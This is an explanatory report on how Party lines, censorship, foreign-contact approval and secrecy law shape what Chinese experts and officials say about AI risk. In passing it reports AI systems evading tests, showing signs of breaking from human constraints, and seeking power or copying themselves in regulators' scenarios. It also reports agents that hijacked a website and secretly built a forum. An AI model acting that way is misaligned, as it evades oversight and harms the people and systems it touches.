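# Political constraints on what Chinese researchers and officials say about AI risk

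## Why is it hard to tell what Chinese experts think about AI risk?

Chinese researchers and officials discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) under political constraints. The Communist Party treats AI as a national priority, censors police what people publish, and rules govern contact with foreigners. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained about "fear-mongering" when asked about American calls to slow AI development at the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. Two months later, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival.

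An outsider cannot tell from either statement what Guo or Qing believes, because Guo was speaking for a ministry and Qing was writing for a journal that exists to explain the Party's thinking. A professor's lecture or a founder's interview poses the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Catastrophic risk, the party-state and the official line

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Chinese regulators described such a loss of control in a 2024 safety framework and did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power, The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

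The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party together with the government, courts, universities and state media that it directs. Party and government can be hard to separate even within one office. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and the public release of AI models, as a government agency might elsewhere. But *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls it the Party's main internet regulator.

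The official line on a subject is the position and set phrases that the Party leadership has approved and expects others to follow. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping made four points about AI at a conference in Shanghai, on open development, risk, exchange between civilisations and global governance. *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three paths by which China leads global AI governance"; Chen, 2026), published in the *People's Daily* in August, begins by quoting all four. Qing quoted the same four in November and called them a guide to action. Readers can learn the official line from this repetition, but very little about what Chen or Qing think.

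### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so "AI *anquan*" can refer to a runaway system, a hacked one, or one that produces politically forbidden text. For years senior Party leaders repeatedly spoke of keeping AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and China's own control of the technology more than how the systems behaved.

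In July 2024 the Party leadership used the word again, in the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years. The decision called for oversight systems for AI *anquan* but did not define the term, so Sheehan looked at where the clause appeared. It was in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, and AI-generated content had a separate section. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. Later commentaries differed in emphasis. An official explainer listed employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

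China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, interprets the word *anquan* more warily. In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which some Western analysts took as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers shared worries. But ten of those companies contributed to standards that the CAC released the following March. The standards require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and the list of 31 risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions sold alongside the standards treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

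A founder who promises *anquan* may therefore be promising that the model will stay under human control, that it won't generate politically awkward text about Taiwan, or both. China Media Project is right that the political meaning comes first in the rules companies must meet, but officials also seem to consider the technical meaning. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models in a later official plan for AI standards.

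### Who speaks, and what they depend on

Central officials depend on the Party for their posts and speak on its behalf, so their remarks are good evidence of policy but not of what they personally believe. Their remarks also tend to fit their roles. Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that one of the country's seven top officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in early 2025.

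Scientists at state laboratories and universities can speak more freely. They include Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both institutions have state backing, and a scientist's standing there depends partly on whether officials keep asking for advice. Sheehan notes that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and often have more influence on policy than their American counterparts. This gives them a reason to speak, but they could lose that influence if officials dislike what they say.

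Company founders depend on the CAC's permission because they must file a model with the regulator and meet its standards before legally launching it in China, as China Media Project explains. They also have less appetite for public debate than American executives do, and less ability to shape it, so it is close to normal for a founder to say nothing about catastrophe. One exception is Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, who joined Chinese and Western scientists in March 2024 in signing a statement on red lines that AI development should not cross.

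The scholars whom foreigners meet most often work on policy at think tanks or universities. Two of them, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined a panel on existential risk that US senator Bernie Sanders hosted in April 2026. Such scholars need Chinese officials to tolerate their contact with foreigners, and they need foreigners to find it worthwhile. The two audiences may want different things. Some of these scholars also have government roles. Xue, for example, has chaired an expert committee of China's science ministry, which in 2021 issued ethical norms that included human control of AI.

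### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran supplied the standard term for a gap between public and private views, "preference falsification". His 1995 book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. Preference falsification involves stating a view one does not hold, whereas self-censorship is leaving something unsaid to avoid trouble.

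The mechanism appears in Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a paper on why revolutions take people by surprise. Each person has a private position *x*, the one he would take in a secret ballot, and chooses a public position *y*, both on a scale from 0 (the government's side) to 1 (the opposition's). He picks *y* to make this sum as large as possible:

V = R(*y*) + N(1 − |*x* − *y*|)

R is the reputation a person gains by publicly expressing a view, *y*, and it grows with the number of people who publicly say the same. N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly, which shrinks as *y* moves away from the person's private view, *x*.

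An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose positions run from 0 (the majority's) to 1 (the critics'), and a scientist's private position is 0.8. She gets 5 points of reputation for siding with the majority or 1 for siding with the critics, plus up to 6 points for honesty, depending on how close her public position is to her private one. Siding with the majority gives her 5 + 6 × 0.2 = 6.2, and siding with the critics gives her 1 + 6 × 0.8 = 5.8, so she sides with the majority. If a few colleagues then speak out, and the reputation points shift to 4.5 for the majority and 1.5 for the critics, the totals become 5.7 and 6.3, and she publicly switches sides even though her private view is the same. This is why Kuran thought that outward agreement could collapse quickly, and why counting public statements can give a badly wrong picture of what a profession thinks.

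Kuran's model needs care when applied to AI in China. He wrote it for contests between a government and its opponents, in which a person who takes a middle position earns no reputation from either side. On AI, the middle is probably the safest position, since Xi himself has endorsed both rapid development and human control. A nervous speaker can say only what they believe but talk more about opportunity and less about extinction. The pressure can also come from sources other than a state. Econlib cites confidential interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, 88% of whom said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did.

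People can sincerely hold beliefs that a controlled information environment has shaped, which is different from misrepresenting what they believe. Kuran (1993) argued in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* that when people misrepresent their beliefs, they impoverish the public discussion from which others form their private views. Ideas that nobody dares to voice can disappear from a society altogether. He separated "hard" beliefs, which rest on observation, inference and analysis, from "soft" ones, which rest only on the fact that other people hold them. An engineer who has watched a model evade a test has a hard belief about that model. Her view of whether AI might end humanity could be hard or soft, depending on whether she has worked through the arguments or picked up the view from people around her.

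Private conversations may reveal that someone is falsifying their views in public, but they won't reveal whether the political environment has shaped what someone believes, because a person whose beliefs were shaped this way will sincerely say the same thing in private.

### Four explanations for a mild statement

There are four main reasons a Chinese expert might say little or nothing about catastrophic risk: a censor removed a stronger statement, the expert self-censored, the expert isn't worried, or the expert has rarely encountered the argument for being worried.

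Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, is an example of this difficulty. Sheehan recounts that in 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. He and his co-authors argued that if such a system improved itself into an "intelligence explosion", the result would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility.

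Gao clearly knew the argument, because he had published it. Censorship doesn't explain it well either, because two other prominent scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, called for research to shift urgently towards safety at the same event. Self-censorship is harder to rule out. Gao sits on high-level advisory bodies and has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, so he has more to lose than most. Still, the simplest reading is that he meant what he said both times, since a scientist can think AGI would be disastrous without safeguards and also think it is a long way off.

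Lack of worry doesn't generally need a political explanation. AI scientists in every country disagree about whether powerful systems could threaten humanity, and when. Some Chinese experts worry about other things. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of the field in China, was pointing to algorithmic bias and deepfakes before ChatGPT appeared, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Others may rank the dangers differently. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and they may sincerely believe it.

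*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) provides the best evidence on the remaining explanations. A research fellow collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Two of the essays were "AI 2027", a scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. Each of these probably drew more than a million readers. The original essays appeared to be freely accessible in China, and 85% of the Chinese pieces reported the arguments neutrally.

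It is therefore hard to claim that Chinese AI researchers have never come across the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Logogram calls the assumption that no such conversation exists in China "quite silly". Unfamiliarity with this argument may be a better explanation for people outside the field, such as provincial officials, since a million readers of technology news is a small audience in a country of China's size.

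The same study also found apparent self-censorship. Only 43% of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial outlet translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The fellow attributed most such cuts to individual writers and editors, because the originals were available and some writers kept the passages on China. Readers' greater interest in technology may also have played a part. The editors cut the politics but kept the warnings about AI, so the study gives little support to the idea that Chinese writers mute those warnings out of fear.

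### When speakers overstate their concern

Official statements can also overstate China's concern about AI risk. In November 2023 China sent a vice minister to the AI Safety Summit in Britain and signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised risks from the most advanced AI systems. Sheehan points out that signing committed China to nothing new, and that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making. Even a government with no fear of AI would therefore have had good reason to sign.

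Individual experts have their own motives. Logogram considers it plausible that some Chinese experts take up AI safety largely to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and thinks this is most likely among those whose interest is recent and shallow. Money can also be a motive. Zhang Bo, for example, is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems.

A stronger suspicion is that Chinese scientists talk about safety to make foreigners complacent while China races ahead. Logogram rejects this because most of the remarks it examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. This is a good argument about scientists speaking at home, but it is much weaker when applied to a diplomat addressing a summit or a scholar whose invitations depend on sounding concerned.

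Officials often combine concern about AI risk with a second political message. In a passage of his July speech that Chen quotes at length, Xi asks for AI to remain under human control, then calls on countries to oppose the overextension of "national security" in AI. Qing makes a similar complaint and ties it to unilateral export controls.

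## What does the Party's official line on AI allow people to say?

People in China can say that AI might escape human control, because Xi Jinping has said so himself. They can probably also say that it might threaten human survival, since the Party's theory journal printed that warning in November 2026. But the official line doesn't allow them to conclude that China should therefore develop AI more slowly. No single document sets out this line, so readers have to piece it together from Party decisions, government plans, regulators' guidance and leaders' speeches, which differ a good deal in authority.

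### How warnings moved up the ranks

The phrase officials repeat most is that AI must always remain under human control. It started in a low-ranking document, the ethical norms that Xue Lan's committee at the science ministry issued in September 2021. Sheehan describes the norms as soft law from one ministry, which didn't necessarily represent the leadership's views. The phrase gained Xi's backing in October 2023, when he introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules that contained almost the same words.

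The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 has a higher rank than either, because the Party's Central Committee adopted it as a programme for the whole country. Its one-line clause on AI reads, in the Party's official English version, "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests that a more direct translation would refer to supervision and regulation. Ministries have to act on the clause, but it gives them very little guidance.

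Regulators added some detail two months later in the AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the CAC's guidance. The framework is guidance for developers and users and has no legal force of its own. Besides the power-seeking AI already described, it covers a system that becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The Straits Times reports that in the second version, released in September 2025, this scenario starts with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and that the drafters added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary later published on the CAC's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

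The CAC's third version appeared on September 14, 2026, at the start of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan. A commentary on the news site 未来网 (Future Network), *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026) ("The smarter AI gets, the more cybersecurity must be 'online'"), counted it among the week's main results. In *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026), the translator David Cowhig posted ChatGPT's summary of the changes. According to it, the new version gives special attention to autonomous agents and to robots and other "embodied" AI. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence, but this one fits with guidelines on agents that the CAC issued jointly with other bodies in May 2026.

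Those guidelines also show that "loss of control" can mean something quite ordinary. They list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, and tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. This sounds like a product fault, whereas the 2024 and 2025 frameworks describe a machine that competes with humanity for power. An official who promises to prevent loss of control may mean either, much as with *anquan*.

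Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, by calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This is the official English text, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, concluded in *China's Mythos Moment* that Xi had raised technical AI safety to the highest policy agenda. That seems fair as a judgement about rank. In ChinaTalk's translation, Xi spoke of "endogenous and derivative risks". Endogenous risks arise inside the technology itself, so he wasn't only talking about misuse by criminals or foreign spies.

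Experts and regulators tended to raise these ideas before Xi or *Qiushi* did. Experts wrote about human control two years before Xi's initiative, and regulators wrote about a loss-of-control scenario almost two years before his Shanghai speech. The expert commentary on the CAC's site mentioned threats to human survival before *Qiushi* did. Scientists may have persuaded their superiors, or the superiors may have been comfortable with the idea all along and let juniors try it out first. The pattern isn't perfect, since China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council as early as July 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

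Whatever its cause, the order matters because researchers who used such words in 2021 could cite only a ministry committee, and they can now quote Xi.

### Development and security

Officials almost never mention the dangers of AI without also mentioning development. Their standard phrase is *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), "coordinate development and security." Qing calls this the "bottom-line consensus" and in one sentence asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to draw safety red lines that nobody may cross.

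Xi made the same pairing in the Shanghai speech, where he compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said that it should run both fast and steadily. The next day, the state news agency Xinhua explained the comparison in *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) ("The dialectics of AI development and governance, seen through the metaphor of the thousand-*li* horse"). The commentators wrote that development needs speed, with steadiness as its foundation, and that a horse without reins might turn into a wild one that humans can't master. MIRI's memo quotes Xi's warning about loss of control but leaves out this comparison, so someone who reads only the memo could think Xi is more single-minded about caution than he is.

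The Party's call for speed comes with numerical targets. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI+" Initiative, a plan to put AI into industry, science, public services and daily life. Such opinions aren't laws, but ministries and provinces are expected to carry them out. The plan aims for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Provincial officials can measure their progress against those percentages, while the plenum's one-line clause on oversight sets no comparable target.

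More recent texts have continued to pair AI development with safety. The revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers both in its new Article 20. As a national law, it binds everyone in a way that opinions and frameworks do not. According to 未来网, Article 20 wrote China's national AI development strategy into legislation for the first time, and its second paragraph introduced the idea of using AI to govern AI risks. The country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for deepening and extending "AI+".

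The Party's pairing of development and security lets people talk about AI risk but not argue for a slowdown. A Party saying holds that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and by that reasoning slower development harms both. An adviser who is convinced that a certain kind of model is dangerous can recommend tests, monitoring, emergency plans or a red line, since all of these help development proceed steadily. If he recommends that China train fewer powerful models, a colleague can use the familiar Party saying to argue that he is weakening national security.

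Officials follow the same reasoning when they propose fixes for rules that are falling behind. Qing complains that technology keeps running ahead of governance, but considers only how to speed up governance, not whether to slow down the technology. Qing wants faster research into trustworthy AI, better tools for spotting deepfakes and tracing vulnerabilities, and AI built into safety testing and emergency response.

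Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang may have come closest to calling for restraint. At Davos in January 2025, he warned that letting reckless competition among countries continue would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. But he was speaking to a foreign audience about countries in general, and he asked for rules negotiated through the United Nations without offering to slow anything down in China. Six months later, at the Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang likewise asked for a global governance framework as soon as possible.

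The Party still accepts some delays. The CAC already holds up individual models until they meet its standards, and ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Zhang Jun's stop button would also serve no purpose unless someone could use it. A Chinese expert can therefore argue for blocking a particular product or halting a system that misbehaves, but runs into difficulty when arguing that the country as a whole should advance more slowly.

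### What a model has to pass

The AI safety rules that affect companies most directly are about content. The generative AI standard that the CAC released in March 2025 lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It took effect on November 1 of that year. The questions must cover every kind of output a service produces, in every language it supports. Developers must also filter their training data and follow set methods for labelling it.

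Some of the 31 risks would be familiar to a safety team anywhere, as China Media Project acknowledges, but the first group, violations of "core socialist values", would not. It includes endangering national security, promoting terrorism and extremism, and undermining national unity and social stability. The sample questions sold alongside the standard show how broadly these headings can apply. They treat the democratisation of Taiwan as undermining national unity, and they suggest that academic research or a public artwork could be a form of terrorism and extremism. Even negative international opinion about China can count as a national security risk.

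Alex Colville, the researcher who wrote the analysis, tested the effect of this training on three Chinese models, in English. He asked each to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and said that the government was working hard to protect the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes and also praised the government's efforts. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model answered that no such process existed. The test was very small, but the answers are what one would expect from developers preparing for this standard.

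DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Huawei, the security firm Qihoo 360 and a subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, all signed the December 2024 safety pledge. The signatories promised a system for testing models that would guarantee "AI safety and security", in the words of the official English version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville objects that ten of the signatories contributed to the standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so they knew when they signed what the CAC would mean by safety.

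The overlap undermines any reading of the pledge as an independent statement of concern about catastrophe, but it doesn't prove that the pledge was empty. Companies that have to please a regulator would help draft its standard whether or not they worried about runaway AI. Two of the scientists involved in the standard have also written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan.

The standard applies to models and does not directly govern what a professor may publish, but it is a useful guide to speech because it shows what the regulator regards as unsafe for the public to read. Western writers discuss the catastrophic risk that AI could help an authoritarian government permanently control information and opinion. Colville points out that the standard is a small step in that direction. A Chinese scholar who applied the argument to China would be producing the kind of text that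 developers are supposed to prevent under the standard.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published his essay on September 13, 2026, in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. The next day, the finance portal JRJ reproduced long passages under the headline *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks and challenges"). Chen opens with the usual balance, writing that China must see the opportunities and seize the initiative, and also recognise the risks and hold the bottom line.

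The first risk Chen names is to political security. He says that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and that hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated fake accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He calls this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.

The second risk, which foreign media reported most, is that American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Chen describes a new phase in which the search for flaws becomes an industry and AI fights AI. The third risk is espionage, in which foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect sensitive data and careless Chinese users hand over more by typing it into foreign products. He also mentions "Lobster", an open-source agent tool that became very popular in China in early 2026, and warns that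 outsiders could use it to take control of devices.

Chen's fourth risk is foreign export controls. He accuses certain countries of using "national security" as a pretext to keep advanced equipment from others and to split the global AI supply chain. He thus lists being denied AI alongside being attacked with it, so an obstacle to development becomes a security threat. The fifth risk is the strain that opaque algorithms, biased data and laws that can't keep up put on social governance. The sixth is the transformation of war, which he illustrates with the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

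None of the six headings in Chen's essay is loss of control over an AI system, though that language was available to him or her. Xi had used it two months earlier, and the CAC released the third version of its AI safety framework the day after the essay appeared. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), a French commentary on the essay, Sacha Halter (2026) notes that Chen borrows wording from Xi's Shanghai speech. Halter argues that the Party's greatest worry about AI is the threat to its own control of politics.

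This is convincing as an account of the ministry's priorities, but less so as an account of the whole Party's. Chen runs the agency that hunts spies and subversion, so he would probably put those first whatever he thought about runaway AI. The order also follows convention, since Xi's "holistic view of national security" makes political security, in practice the Party's hold on power, the foundation of every other kind. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), a short notice in a Chinese business outlet, presents the essay as part of carrying out the five-year plan's section on national security, which is a minister's job.

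An earlier essay by Chen is easy to confuse with this one, because it appeared in *Qiushi* and also has a list of six. Trivium China (2026), a policy research firm, summarised it in April. The list covers threats to China in general, including separatism, terrorism and foreign-backed subversion, and Chen discusses AI mainly in connection with great-power competition and the war with Iran. Five months later Chen devoted a whole essay to AI.

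The ministry does publicise cases of AI slipping its constraints. On September 17, four days after the essay, it released details of AI that had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum", according to China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026). The case probably involved the OpenAI agents that had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. If so, the ministry was publicising runaway behaviour by an American company's systems, which is much easier politically than publicising it in a Chinese company's.

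### The *Qiushi* essay

Foreign accounts of the November essay often give its title as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". That is the title of an extract posted on the journal's website on November 27. The full essay appeared in issue 22 on November 16, under a title about how to meet those challenges. The extract keeps only the first of the essay's three parts, which lists problems and includes the warning about human survival. It leaves out the complaints about geopolitics and the proposed remedies.

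The journal gives the author's name as Qing Yuan (青原) and lists no post or institution. Party publications often print collective work under pen names, so "Qing Yuan" may be a group. The journal does not label the essay as an editorial or as the work of a leader, either of which would have given it more weight.

The warning is a single sentence at the end of a list of cross-border dangers, after deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military AI that might escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing finds it more alarming still that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and writes that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival. A few lines earlier, Qing says advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, with abilities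 that traditional assessments can hardly predict.

The proposals that follow are surprisingly mild. Qing does not suggest a pause, a cap on computing power or any limit on training, and asks for red lines without saying where they should be. Qing recommends that countries start with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Full agreement is out of reach for now, Qing argues, which is hard to dispute, but this order would make the gravest danger in the essay one of the last that governments discuss.

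It is unclear whether the essay marks a change of policy. Among the reactions that the blogger Jacques Thibodeau collected in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view, and notes that it doesn't call for slowing down. He also reports a disagreement about the key term. Qing writes *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst", meaning a period of very rapid progress. The usual Chinese term for runaway self-improvement is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸).

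Even on the looser translation, Qing still says that AI could acquire goals of its own and endanger humanity, though the mechanism is vaguer. There are better reasons than the translation to doubt that policy has changed. The expert commentary on the CAC's website had already raised threats to human survival, and Qing's proposals stay within what Xi had said in July, down to a closing reference to the thousand-*li* horse.

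But Sheehan's claim was about language, and on that he appears to be right. A warning that previously appeared in a technical commentary on a regulator's website is now in *Qiushi*, the journal that Party cadres read for guidance. The journal's editors repeated it word for word eleven days later, which suggests they didn't consider it a mistake. The most likely effect is that other speakers can now cite *Qiushi* if anyone accuses them of importing foreign alarmism.

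Company leaders can still openly pursue the process that Qing seems to fear, within days of the Party's journal warning about it. Thibodeau notes that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".

### What the line endorses, tolerates and excludes

Anyone may repeat the claims that leaders and official plans state outright. Party outlets have also printed claims that no leader has adopted. In January 2026, for instance, the Party newspaper published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (People's Daily, 2026) ("Why is the world paying attention to super AI?"), a dialogue on superintelligence between one of its commentators and the scientist Zeng Yi. Zeng had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's memo, and this evidently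 didn't disqualify him from appearing in the newspaper.

The excluded claims involve more inference. No published rule forbids saying that China should slow down. But the idea appears in none of the texts above, it contradicts the pairing of development and security, and the foreign ministry dismissed it as "fear-mongering" when Americans proposed it. "Excluded" in the table therefore means that a speaker could cite no official text in support, not that punishment would follow.

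| Claim | Status | Text |
|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control, and governments should act to forestall its loss | Endorsed | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
| China should spread AI quickly through the economy | Endorsed | State Council "AI+" Opinions, August 2025 |
| Hostile forces can use AI to threaten China's political system | Endorsed | Chen's essay, September 2026 |
| AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival | Tolerated | Qing's essay, November 2026 |
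| Superintelligence is a fit subject for public discussion | Tolerated | People's Daily dialogue with Zeng Yi, January 2026 |
| China should slow or pause the development of AI because of the danger | Excluded | Contradicts the "bottom-line consensus" on development and security in Qing's essay |
| The Party's own use of AI to control information is a catastrophic risk | Excluded | Conflicts with "core socialist values" in the generative AI standard, in force since November 2025 |

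## How does the party-state control what researchers and officials say?

The party-state controls the people who might speak about AI risk and the places where they might publish, but it has hardly any rules about the topic itself. It mostly uses tools it built before anyone in government worried about AI. These tools reach nearly every expert in the field, because most experts work for state universities and laboratories or for companies that need official permission to launch a product.

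### Instructions to editors and platforms

The Party's propaganda department and the CAC tell news organisations which stories to run, which to drop and what wording to use. They rarely publish these instructions, so outsiders usually see only the results. In September 2025 microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, discussing organ transplants and living to 150. According to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), the authorities asked media organisations to withdraw the video, and discussion of "150 years old" on Chinese platforms surged and then disappeared. One user said that a joke about immortality, sent to a colleague on the messaging app WeChat, never arrived. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist, and the claim about WeChat comes from posts on X, but a second user tried the same phrase and had the same experience.

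Platforms do most of the deleting themselves. According to Law, software scans text, photos and videos, and human reviewers then decide the unclear cases. Researchers call one weakness of this arrangement the "authoritarian data problem". People who expect deletion censor themselves or use coded language, so the software has fewer examples of forbidden speech to learn from.

Journalists also face personal penalties. *China's Media Regulator Places New Restrictions on Journalists and News Organizations*, a notice from the CECC, a US congressional commission, describes 2014 rules that required journalists to sign secrecy pledges to renew their press cards. A journalist who broke the rules could lose the card or face limits on future work in news, and in severe cases the employer could lose its licence for poor supervision. An editor who is unsure about publishing an alarming interview therefore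 also has to consider the risk to colleagues' jobs.

Academic institutes can lose publications in a similar way. In early 2022, an institute at Peking University published a report concluding that China would suffer more than the United States if the two countries decoupled their technology industries. The report disappeared from the web shortly afterwards, according to CPNN's *China: Academic dissent emerges on war in Ukraine but is censored*.

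### Approval to deal with foreigners

Chinese academics who want to deal with foreigners usually need *shenpi* (审批), or review and approval, from their university's international office and sometimes from a government department. *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges* (Zhang 2022), a report for a research centre at Leiden University, is the fullest account. Academics have long needed approval for trips and conferences. They now also need it to give interviews to foreign media and to attend events in China that foreigners organise.

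In 2020 universities extended their notice rules for in-person events to online seminars. Scholars must give 15 days' notice to attend one and three months' notice to organise one. Zhang found no central order for this, but universities in different parts of the country used almost identical wording, so a ministry probably coordinated it. Some organisers open registration less than two weeks before an event, so Chinese scholars who follow the rule can't attend.

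Some employers go further. In a 2021 proposal, Jia Qingguo, a professor of international relations at Peking University and a member of China's national political advisory body, wrote that certain institutions required approval for meeting any foreigner, made staff bring a colleague and write a detailed record afterwards, and allowed no more than two meetings a year with the same foreigner.

Jia (2021) made these complaints openly in his proposal, *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories*. He began by quoting Xi on the value of openness and said that the controls stopped scholars from telling China's story well. A well-placed insider can evidently criticise a policy by appealing to the leadership's own goals. An AI scientist could use the same method to ask for stronger safeguards.

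Some of these rules have purposes other than controlling speech. Zhang traces limits on the length of trips and the size of delegations to Xi's campaign against corruption and waste, which began in 2012. In about 2019 the education ministry let 75 leading universities approve some travel themselves. This should save time, but a cautious university can be as strict as a ministry. The ministry has also taken such powers back before. Six universities gained the right to approve their own international conferences in 2001 and lost it in 2007, according to South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*.

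Zhang reports that natural scientists are much less likely than social scientists to meet political interference. Talks on catastrophic AI risk don't fit clearly into either category, because many include both computer science, such as a method for detecting deception in a model, and foreign policy, such as a proposal for a treaty between China and the United States. Officials can also change their minds about which subjects count as political. After China stopped some scholars from taking part in a foreign conference, an academic told Michigan Public (2022) that universities were withdrawing topics that had previously seemed harmless.

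### Secrecy law

Secrecy rules apply to scientists more directly than rules about opinion do. Zhang found that administrators at universities specialising in science worry more about leaks of classified technology than about what scholars say about China. Administrators generally forbid staff to take classified papers or devices abroad. The Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute, generally does not let anyone who handles "core" secrets take private trips abroad.

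It is hard to know what counts as a secret. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could have adverse effects if leaked. Peking University told staff attending foreign online conferences to observe the "relevant" secrecy rules. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, asked whether that would stop a scholar from sharing analysis based on the university's own databases.

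A Chinese scientist can argue in general terms that AI might end humanity without revealing any secrets. But the most persuasive evidence may come from tests of a laboratory's own unreleased models. A careful scientist would hesitate to describe those tests abroad, and may well cite American experiments instead. If this inference is right, secrecy law makes Chinese scientists' concerns sound more abstract than they are, and makes the danger look more foreign.

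### Passports and exit bans

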